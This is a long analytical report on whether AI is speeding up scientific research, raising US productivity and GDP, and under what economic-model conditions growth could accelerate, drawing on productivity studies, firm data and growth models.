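| What researchers were improving | Yearly fall in research productivity |
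|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Death rates from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 5.1% |

Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, since growth in total factor productivity dropped by less than half.

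Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity has fallen across the whole economy as well as within individual technologies. Because the whole economy includes new technologies, they use this finding to answer the objection that each technology may run into diminishing returns while researchers keep opening up new ones, as when electric power followed steam. Their measure of research effort is more open to criticism, because it counts spending on films, music and books. But even if true effort had grown only fivefold, research productivity would have fallen about ninefold.

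The same figures give β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. Chip density grew about 35% a year, so its β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. TFP grew about 1.65% a year, so β for the economy is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1.

Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy, but only because chips have improved so much faster. Doubling chip density raises the research effort needed for the next 1% gain by about 15%, while doubling total factor productivity multiplies it by about 8.6. The same increase in research effort from AI would therefore produce much larger gains in a field like chips than in the economy as a whole.

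### Why mathematics moved first

AI's contribution is easiest to see in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

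In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the most notoriously difficult problems in computing. A month later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes.

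AI now produces less famous results in large numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists a Lean-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in a single batch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before review) disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August.

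AI benefits in mathematics from the fact that computers can check proofs. Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, and mathematicians can trust a checked result without spending months reviewing it. Mathematics also needs no laboratory or patients, so a model can work as fast as its chips allow. Few other fields have both advantages. An economist, for example, can do a whole study on a computer, but no program can certify that the conclusion is right.

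These are major discoveries, but they may do little for technology. Computer scientists mostly learn from the Unique Games result which algorithms not to look for. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof confirms that work more than it opens up new uses. The linear programming algorithm could be useful sooner, since airlines and factories use linear programming to plan, but existing software already solves most of these planning problems quickly.

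### More papers, and perhaps more discoveries

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rose from about 800 to 1,665 for its 2027 edition, even though new rules limited each author to five submissions. The programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Some of the extra papers probably contain real advances, but the count alone can't show how many.

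The largest study of AI and publishing covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues used a language model to identify almost 310,000 that used AI, according to Physics World. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that AI use also narrowed the range of topics by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%, because AI-assisted work moves towards areas with plenty of data.

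The threefold difference doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, and for most of the period that meant specialised software rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI may also have had more money or larger teams. Estimates based on signs of AI in researchers' writing are lower: users post 36% more preprints a month on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science). These estimates have the same weakness, since busy researchers may be quicker to take up AI.

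A randomised trial avoids that problem. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one that began in March with social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice did produce more than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher.

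This result suggests that part of the gap between AI users and non-users reflects who chooses to use AI. It is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help, because social science papers often take years and the extra projects may still become papers. Many people in the control group also used AI; 35% used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of somewhat more AI use, and a comparison with no AI use might have shown a bigger difference.

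More papers would not necessarily mean more progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an argument by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that the number of papers has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. They expect AI to widen that gap by speeding up the production of papers without removing whatever holds progress back.

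In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit with Claude for exact calculations. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions their fields cared about. A count of papers would not have shown this difference in scientific value.

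### Proteins, drugs and materials

Experimental scientists use AI heavily, but mostly for work outside the experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Those surveyed thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on research. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

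Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT use. In *Science at the Frontier*, they analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Both studies come from companies that sell the tools, and people who sign up for a research plan probably like AI more than most, so the usage data are more informative than the opinions.

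AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the strongest case of AI changing an experimental field. According to AI Frontiers, structural biology problems that once took months now take hours. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites work by Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold also shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. This contrasts with the narrowing found in Evans's study. A likely reason is that AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, while many AI tools are useful only where data already exist.

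According to studies reviewed by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and at firms with enough expertise to weed out false positives. AI-designed drugs have reached clinical trials, but AI Frontiers reported no shortening of approval times as of May 2026.

Clinical trials limit the benefit of faster drug discovery. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. Even instant discovery would cut the total only from ten years to seven. Choosing better candidates could matter more. If one drug in ten gets through trials today and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though each would take just as long.

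Materials science has a similar problem. AI can search vast numbers of possible compounds, but somebody has to make the promising ones and test them. A 2023 study cited by Bazzichi and colleagues found that generative AI could not handle complicated questions requiring specialist knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now handle more of these questions, but somebody would still have to make and test the compounds.

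### From twofold to fifteenfold

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates what would happen if researchers used AI wherever it works. Its lead authors, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom), classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, surveyed 528 researchers and used an economic model to calculate several scenarios.

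| Scenario | Field | Research output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely used | Statistics | 2.02 times |
| Current AI, widely used | Computer science | 1.96 times |
| AI does all non-physical work | Statistics and computer science | up to 15 or 16 times |
| AI does all non-physical work | Chemistry and biology | 3 to 4 times |

The figures for current AI come from 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, and those for chemistry and biology come from EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). The study presents them as scenarios that depend on assumptions, not as forecasts.

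Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same results. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 50 of them at negligible cost, a researcher can finish two projects in the time one used to take. According to 新智元, current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. At the median, output would rise about 1.6-fold. A 15-fold rise would require leaving people with only about 7% of the original work. A three- or fourfold rise would leave them with 33% or 25%, which is plausible for fields with a lot of laboratory work.

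Estimates of AI's effect on scientific output also have to account for tasks that delay the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how the gain depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

Researchers don't yet use AI as fully as even the lower scenario assumes. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of sessions in Claude's general-purpose apps, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The session data are also a poor guide to which tasks researchers use Claude for, because in a test the study's classifier assigned about three in ten sessions to the wrong research task. It identified the field correctly 83% of the time. Language models also scored which tasks AI can do, so the doubling is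 a rough estimate of potential.

The 15-fold scenario requires AI to do every non-physical step, including deciding what is worth studying. EconoTimes reports that about 40% of surveyed researchers who actively use AI expect models to carry out entire projects without human direction by 2030. That seems plausible in mathematics, where AI has advanced furthest, but less so in fields where, as Schwartz found, specialists still have to direct the model to an interesting question.

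Even these gains look less dramatic beside the historical growth in research effort. Effort has grown 4.3% a year since the 1930s, a rate at which it doubles in about 16 years and grows 15-fold in about 63. A one-time doubling of research output would therefore add as much research as 16 years of that growth. This would be valuable, but ideas would keep getting harder to find afterwards.

### Checking and testing

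When AI makes papers and hypotheses easier to produce, more of the work is checking and testing them. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent substantial time verifying AI output. In the ChatGPT study, scientists followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions.

Journals and conferences face the same problem on a larger scale, because the number of human reviewers doesn't grow with the number of submissions. STOC now requires a video of an author explaining each paper, which is harder to produce without understanding the work. Lean can check proofs, but reviewers must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the theorem matters.

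A backlog of hypotheses can still be useful if AI is good at ranking them. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year, and five are usually true. If AI suggests 1,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. If 15 of the 100 that AI ranks highest are true, discoveries triple with no extra experiments. If the ranking is no better than chance, the other 900 add nothing. Much of AI's value in experimental science may therefore depend on how well it helps choose which experiments to run.

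Researchers may also choose less ambitious experiments. The scientists in Google's survey reported a shift towards safer questions, and Bazzichi and colleagues show how competition could cause a similar shift among firms. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, so firms at first aim for more radical inventions. But AI also helps their rivals, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it. Past some level of automation, firms may switch to smaller, quicker improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster, because these improvements come more often, but its growth can also slow if firms become cautious enough. Nobody has yet measured how close real firms are to that point.

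### Signs that the gains are compounding

AI Frontiers suggests tracking measures such as patents per dollar of research spending, the time from a project's start to its first patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. In May 2026 it found no obvious upturn in American patents per researcher. Many of the mathematical results came later, but they would hardly affect patents, and this year's experimental work will take time to lead to patent filings. Flat figures so far are therefore only weak evidence against a speed-up.

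An upturn in research productivity could still be a level effect, a one-time rise that would stop once scientists had adopted AI. If the gains were compounding, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity would keep rising after nearly all scientists were using AI. The measure would have to count spending on AI as research effort, because otherwise it would overstate the productivity of human researchers by including work done by AI.

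AI Frontiers proposes a related test: whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. This may happen first in mathematics. For the wider economy, chip density and crop yields would be more informative, because they measure useful technology directly and respond sooner than TFP, which rises only once new products have spread.

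## Has AI raised productivity and output so far?

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Companies spend money building it, which shows up in GDP almost at once. People also use it, which raises productivity if they get more done per hour. This spending stops adding to growth once it levels off, so any lasting acceleration would have to come from use. American data so far show a modest effect from the spending and a very small, uncertain one from use.

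### Spending on data centres

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly above its long-run average, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Business investment in information-processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI contributed less to GDP growth than these figures suggest, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP counts only domestic production.

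GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP doesn't change. If the company pays American builders $100 million to build a data center for those servers, GDP rises by nearly that amount.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the overall effect using the US Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for domestic production. In the simulation, the data centres raised GDP by about 0.3% in total. The boom in AI shares also made households richer and encouraged them to spend more. Together, the two effects raised GDP in the model by about 0.6%.

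These effects are cumulative since mid-2024, so even the 0.6% amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Furman calculates that if the building boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

The import share is uncertain. Federal Reserve economists put it at about half, which would mean the extra spending directly adds about 0.65% of GDP instead of 0.3%. Furman also warns in *What If* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders estimated it from calm periods. The true effect could well be twice as large as Furman's estimate. Even then, it would be far smaller than an earlier Furman figure might suggest. Fortune (2025) reported his figure that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted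 for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but this counts investment without subtracting imports. Furman added at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere.

Some of that displacement is now visible. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that can't find construction workers. High mortgage rates and deportations have also held back building, so AI explains only part of the decline.

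### How much people use AI at work

The fullest official review of AI's effects is a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The four economists, who did most of the analysis in June, think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, but they find only small ones so far. The table gives their adoption figures, as reported in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of the paper.

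| Who uses AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms, in the Census Bureau's survey | about 20% |
| Firms, in other surveys | 58% to 78% |
| Workers who use it for their job | over 40% |
| Workers who use it for their job every day | about 10% |
| Adults who use it outside work (2025) | about 50% |

Survey estimates of AI adoption by firms differ partly because they measure different things. The 78% in an earlier Federal Reserve note is the share of the labour force whose employers have adopted AI, as TechInformed explains, whereas the Census Bureau counts firms. Suppose one company employs 800 people and four others employ 50 each, and only the largest uses AI. Then 20% of firms use AI, but 80% of workers have an employer that does. The wording of the questions also affects the results, and some executives may overstate their company's use.

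The 10% figure is probably the most important one in the table for productivity. Most firms that have adopted AI use it for a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance. Use in research and development is still fairly low, although AI could do the most for long-run growth there.

AI's effect on prices is easier to find. Prices for a group of consumer goods that includes computers and audio and video equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for three years. Memory chips and circuit boards became more expensive because data centres need so many of them. Software prices rose too, perhaps because companies passed on the cost of new AI features. If AI made businesses much more productive, prices should eventually fall, but the economists see no sign of that yet.

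The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to that of older workers in the same occupations and workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly cut hiring rather than laying off staff. AI may now be doing work that firms used to give to beginners, which would raise productivity. Or firms may be hiring less because they expect AI to do that work later.

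### A productivity pickup that started too early

American productivity growth has risen in recent years. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the rise to other causes because it began before generative AI had spread. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and firms took much longer to make serious use of such tools. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, finds the same timing, with productivity above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. A few industries account for most of the gain. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the national pickup.

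The timing doesn't rule out that AI contributed in 2025 and 2026, when its use was much wider, because it could have kept productivity growth high after the original causes faded. Testing this requires separating better technology from other causes of higher output per hour. Federal Reserve research attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). A factory that runs its machines harder because orders are strong produces more per hour of work without any new technology.

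The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes this effect. It grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. TFP slightly understates AI's effect because it also leaves out gains from extra equipment, such as computers bought to run AI, and figures for a single year are noisy. Still, a large improvement in technology should have raised TFP by more than 0.07%.

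In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The exception is the information sector, which includes software. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's. Gains from AI should appear here first because programmers adopted it early. But Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. These companies sell a great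 deal with relatively few staff, so they could raise the sector's productivity even if other software companies gained nothing from using AI.

### What workplace studies have found

Studies of individual workers usually find larger gains. In one of the best known, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

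Results for software development vary much more. GitHub's researchers asked 95 developers to build a simple web server, and those with its Copilot assistant finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that this result, from one exercise of about two hours, became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. Dubach (2026) notes that they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

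The trial used tools from early 2025, and few people now cite it as a guide to current ones. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but announced in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable. According to METR (2026), more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and participants sometimes held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If AI halved the time needed for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, the true average saving would be 25%, but the measured saving would be zero if developers withheld every task that AI speeds up. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time one task takes no longer measures how much they get done in a day.

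*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculates an average speedup of 6% from the new data. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warns against posts that present the experiment as proof of an 18% gain. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 6% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

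### Why faster coding doesn't mean as much more software

The largest recent study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), measures both how quickly people work and what firms finish. It uses records of about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all, and assumes that output in both groups would have followed similar paths without AI.

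| What they measured | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% more |
| Code submitted for review | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | no clear change; a rise of more than 12% ruled out |
| Total employment at the firm | no clear change; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |

Finished projects could have grown, which would hide a gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each task would have taken an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

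Much of the gap between the increase in code and the increase in finished software exists because writing code is only part of making software. Dubach puts it at 25 to 35% of the work. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes it 30% faster, the project still takes 93 hours, so the firm can finish only about 7% more projects. Chen and Stratton's result does not rule out a modest gain of this size.

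AI can also create more work for other people. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose reviewing takes 20 hours of that 100-hour project and AI-written code raises this to 25. The project then takes 98 hours, so most of the time saved is lost. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed the same developers for 28 months until AI wrote most of their code, also identifies human review as the limit. Firms may avoid this limit by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but then they have to trust code that no person has checked.

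Outside software, faster work on one task may not raise output. A customer-support team that can answer 15% more questions an hour doesn't produce more if customers ask the same number of questions. The firm gains only if it employs fewer people or gives its staff other useful work.

### Is the effect small, delayed or mismeasured?

AI systems have improved enormously since 2022, with little visible effect on national productivity. Limited use may be enough to explain this. If a tenth of workers use AI every day and gain as much as the customer-support agents did, output per hour across the economy rises by 1.5%. Over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year. If as small a share of the gain reaches finished output as in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the figure falls below 0.2 percentage points. Productivity growth often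 changes by more than that from one quarter to the next, so such an effect would be hard to see clearly.

The gains may also be real but delayed, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm might have 100 people who each produce one unit a day. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, output drops to 90 for the same number of hours. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and everyone is 15% more productive, so output rises to 115. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

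Electricity followed a similar course. American factories began installing electric motors late in the nineteenth century, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour then grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the boost faded, as Frey (2026) recounts in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

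These precedents make a delay plausible, as does the evidence that most firms still use AI in only a few departments. But the precedents are technologies that eventually raised productivity, and a disappointing technology would look the same in its early years. Frey expects AI to fall short of even the computer boom because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

The J-curve also can't be hiding very large gains today. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, it would have to reach about 3% of GDP, or $1 trillion a year. That is more than the 2.5% of GDP that Furman estimates Americans now spend on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. Firms can hardly be spending that much on reorganising around a tool that a tenth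 of workers use daily, but they could be spending enough to hide a few tenths of a point of annual growth.

The third possibility is that AI has already raised output but the statistics don't capture it. GDP measures market value, so it leaves out most of the benefit people get from a free chatbot. If someone uses one to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $300 for, GDP may even fall. Price indexes can also hide gains in output. When a software company adds AI features and charges 10% more, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase reflects a better product. If they treat all of it as inflation, they record no extra output. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Their main model links AI to higher productivity, but the results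 depend on how they set the model up.

Mismeasurement is less convincing as an explanation for what happens inside firms. Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks and projects, which do not depend on price indexes, and still found no clear increase in one of the industries most affected by AI. The value people get from free consumer use, which may well be large, would not explain why businesses aren't producing much more.

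### Data that would tell them apart

Economists can best separate these explanations by following the same firms for several years. If reorganisation is causing a delay, early adopters' lead over other firms should grow each year after adoption, and those that retrained staff and redesigned their work should gain more than those that only bought subscriptions. If heavy users show no lead after several years, the effect is probably small.

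To test for mismeasurement, researchers need to compare official estimates of an industry's output with physical counts, such as insurance claims processed or customer problems solved. If the counts rise much faster than the official estimates, the statistics are missing some of the growth in output. Surveys of how people spend their time and what they would pay to keep a free chatbot would measure the benefits to consumers better than GDP does.

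Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers still lack accurate, detailed data on how many firms and workers use AI and what they use it for. Yes-or-no questions about adoption help little because they count a company that tried a chatbot once the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around agents. A survey that recorded hours of use and could be linked to each firm's output would be much better.

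Until then, the information sector is probably the best place to look. If its productivity keeps growing quickly even when economists exclude the companies that make AI models, and its customers receive more finished software as well as more code, that would be the first strong sign that using AI raises productivity. If the rapid growth were confined to the model makers, the economy would have gained a profitable new industry, but AI would not yet have made other companies more productive.

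## Under what conditions could economic growth keep accelerating?

AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, but that is weak evidence about how an economy would grow if AI did most of the work. In many standard growth models, the growth rate of such an economy would rise every year. The models differ in how much work AI must take over before growth accelerates, and in how long the acceleration would take to become noticeable.

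### Two readings of history

World economic growth sped up over thousands of years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, in which feedback between population growth and new ideas drives this acceleration. It also cites David Roodman's 2020 work, in which long-run growth roughly follows a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The data for most of that period are poor, and economists still argue about whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, but the Industrial Revolution was a clear acceleration on either view.

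American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year since around 1870, which is evidence against acceleration. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist. Many of these inventions automated part of research, for example through better instruments. Jones suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

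The usual explanation for the difference between the two records is that people in richer societies stopped having more children, so from around 1900 extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The number of people with ideas no longer rose in step with output, and research effort kept growing mainly because a larger share of people went into research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that this account also fits the twentieth century, when the growth rate of world output stopped rising as population growth slowed. They allow that institutions may matter more than population, in which case adding workers would do less to speed up growth.

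AI could restore the link between higher output and a larger workforce, because companies can use output to buy chips that run more AI workers. Adding AI workers takes months, whereas raising and educating a person takes about two decades.

The same mathematics covers early farmers and AI workers. Let output be A × X^a, where A is the level of technology and X is an input that grows in line with output. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when X rises by 1%. If X also produces the ideas, growth keeps accelerating when

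a + 1/β > 1

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the US economy β is about 3.1, so 1/β is 0.32 and a has to exceed 0.68. For early farmers X was the population, and a was below 1 because land was limited. In a modern economy people are still essential and their number doesn't rise with output. Only machines and buildings do, and their a is roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which is too low.

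### Automating production

Trammell and Korinek consider machines that can do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to build 0.4 new machines, and owners reinvest half of that output. Ignoring wear and tear, the number of machines and their total output then grow exponentially at 20% a year. If engineers also raise each machine's output by 2% a year, growth accelerates, reaching 40% a year after 35 years.

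Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year without any new technology. If the economy invests 20% of its output, the computing power that replaces one worker must cost less than about $15,000. If it invests 10%, the limit is about $5,600. They estimate that the actual cost was about $15,000 at the chip prices of the time, assuming AI software as efficient as the human brain. Chips now provide much more computing power per dollar, but estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough. Their cost estimate also excludes the robot bodies that AI would need for nursing or construction.

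Trammell and Korinek think the fixed supply of land and minerals would slow growth much less than people expect, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income. In their model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. With technology improving 1% a year, growth is about 1.5% today, when that share is about two-thirds, and would be 20% if the share fell to 5%. The 20% figure assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If resources proved hard to replace, their share would rise as everything else became plentiful, and growth would slow.

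### Automating research

If AI automates research but people still have to make the goods, the number of AI researchers can grow only as fast as output. Growth would then keep accelerating only if β were below 1, but β is about 3 for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek calculate that fully automating research would still raise the long-run growth rate of technology from about a third of the population growth rate to about half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year.

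The temporary effect could be much larger. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. A few years of that growth would bring a big jump in technology, which researchers might use to work out how to automate production too.

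Trammell and Korinek also explain why β might be lower for AI researchers. Companies can copy the best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have joined the profession. A single large AI system may also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can keep in mind. On the other hand, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more researchers would not speed them up. Some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so research would again depend on the growth of production.

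### Automating both

Growth accelerates easily in the models when both production and research are automated. If natural resources receive 5% of income and machines can supply everything else, a is 0.95 and a + 1/β is 1.27, well above the threshold. With these numbers, AI would need to do only about 16% of the research in Trammell and Korinek's version for growth to accelerate.

Partial automation is harder to analyse, because the tasks that people still do can hold back the rest. Epoch AI built its GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to simulate this. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year at about 50 to 70% of tasks. They then added frictions: companies that can't capture all the benefits of their AI research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change jobs.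 Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

GATE's growth percentages are probably too high, because much of the growth comes from very high AI investment, which pays for the AI workers. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 30 times what the five biggest spenders plan for 2026. Switching on the first two frictions cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above anything seen. The default run also had growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. GATE leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology, but it also leaves out general technological progress, which would make growth faster.

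A short wave of automation could also look like lasting acceleration. If it raised output tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33% a year and then fall back. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance that widespread automation will occur this century and be followed by growth of at least 30% a year. They warn against much confidence in that estimate, because it comes from applying the models to conditions nobody has observed.

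### A condition for faster-than-exponential growth

Davidson and colleagues give a more detailed condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It allows AI to do different shares of the work in different parts of the economy. Growth becomes faster than exponential if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

- f_Y is the share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does.
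- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares it does of software research, chip research and all other research.
- β_S, β_H and β_A are the values of β for those three kinds of research.
- α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1−α is labour's share, about 0.6.

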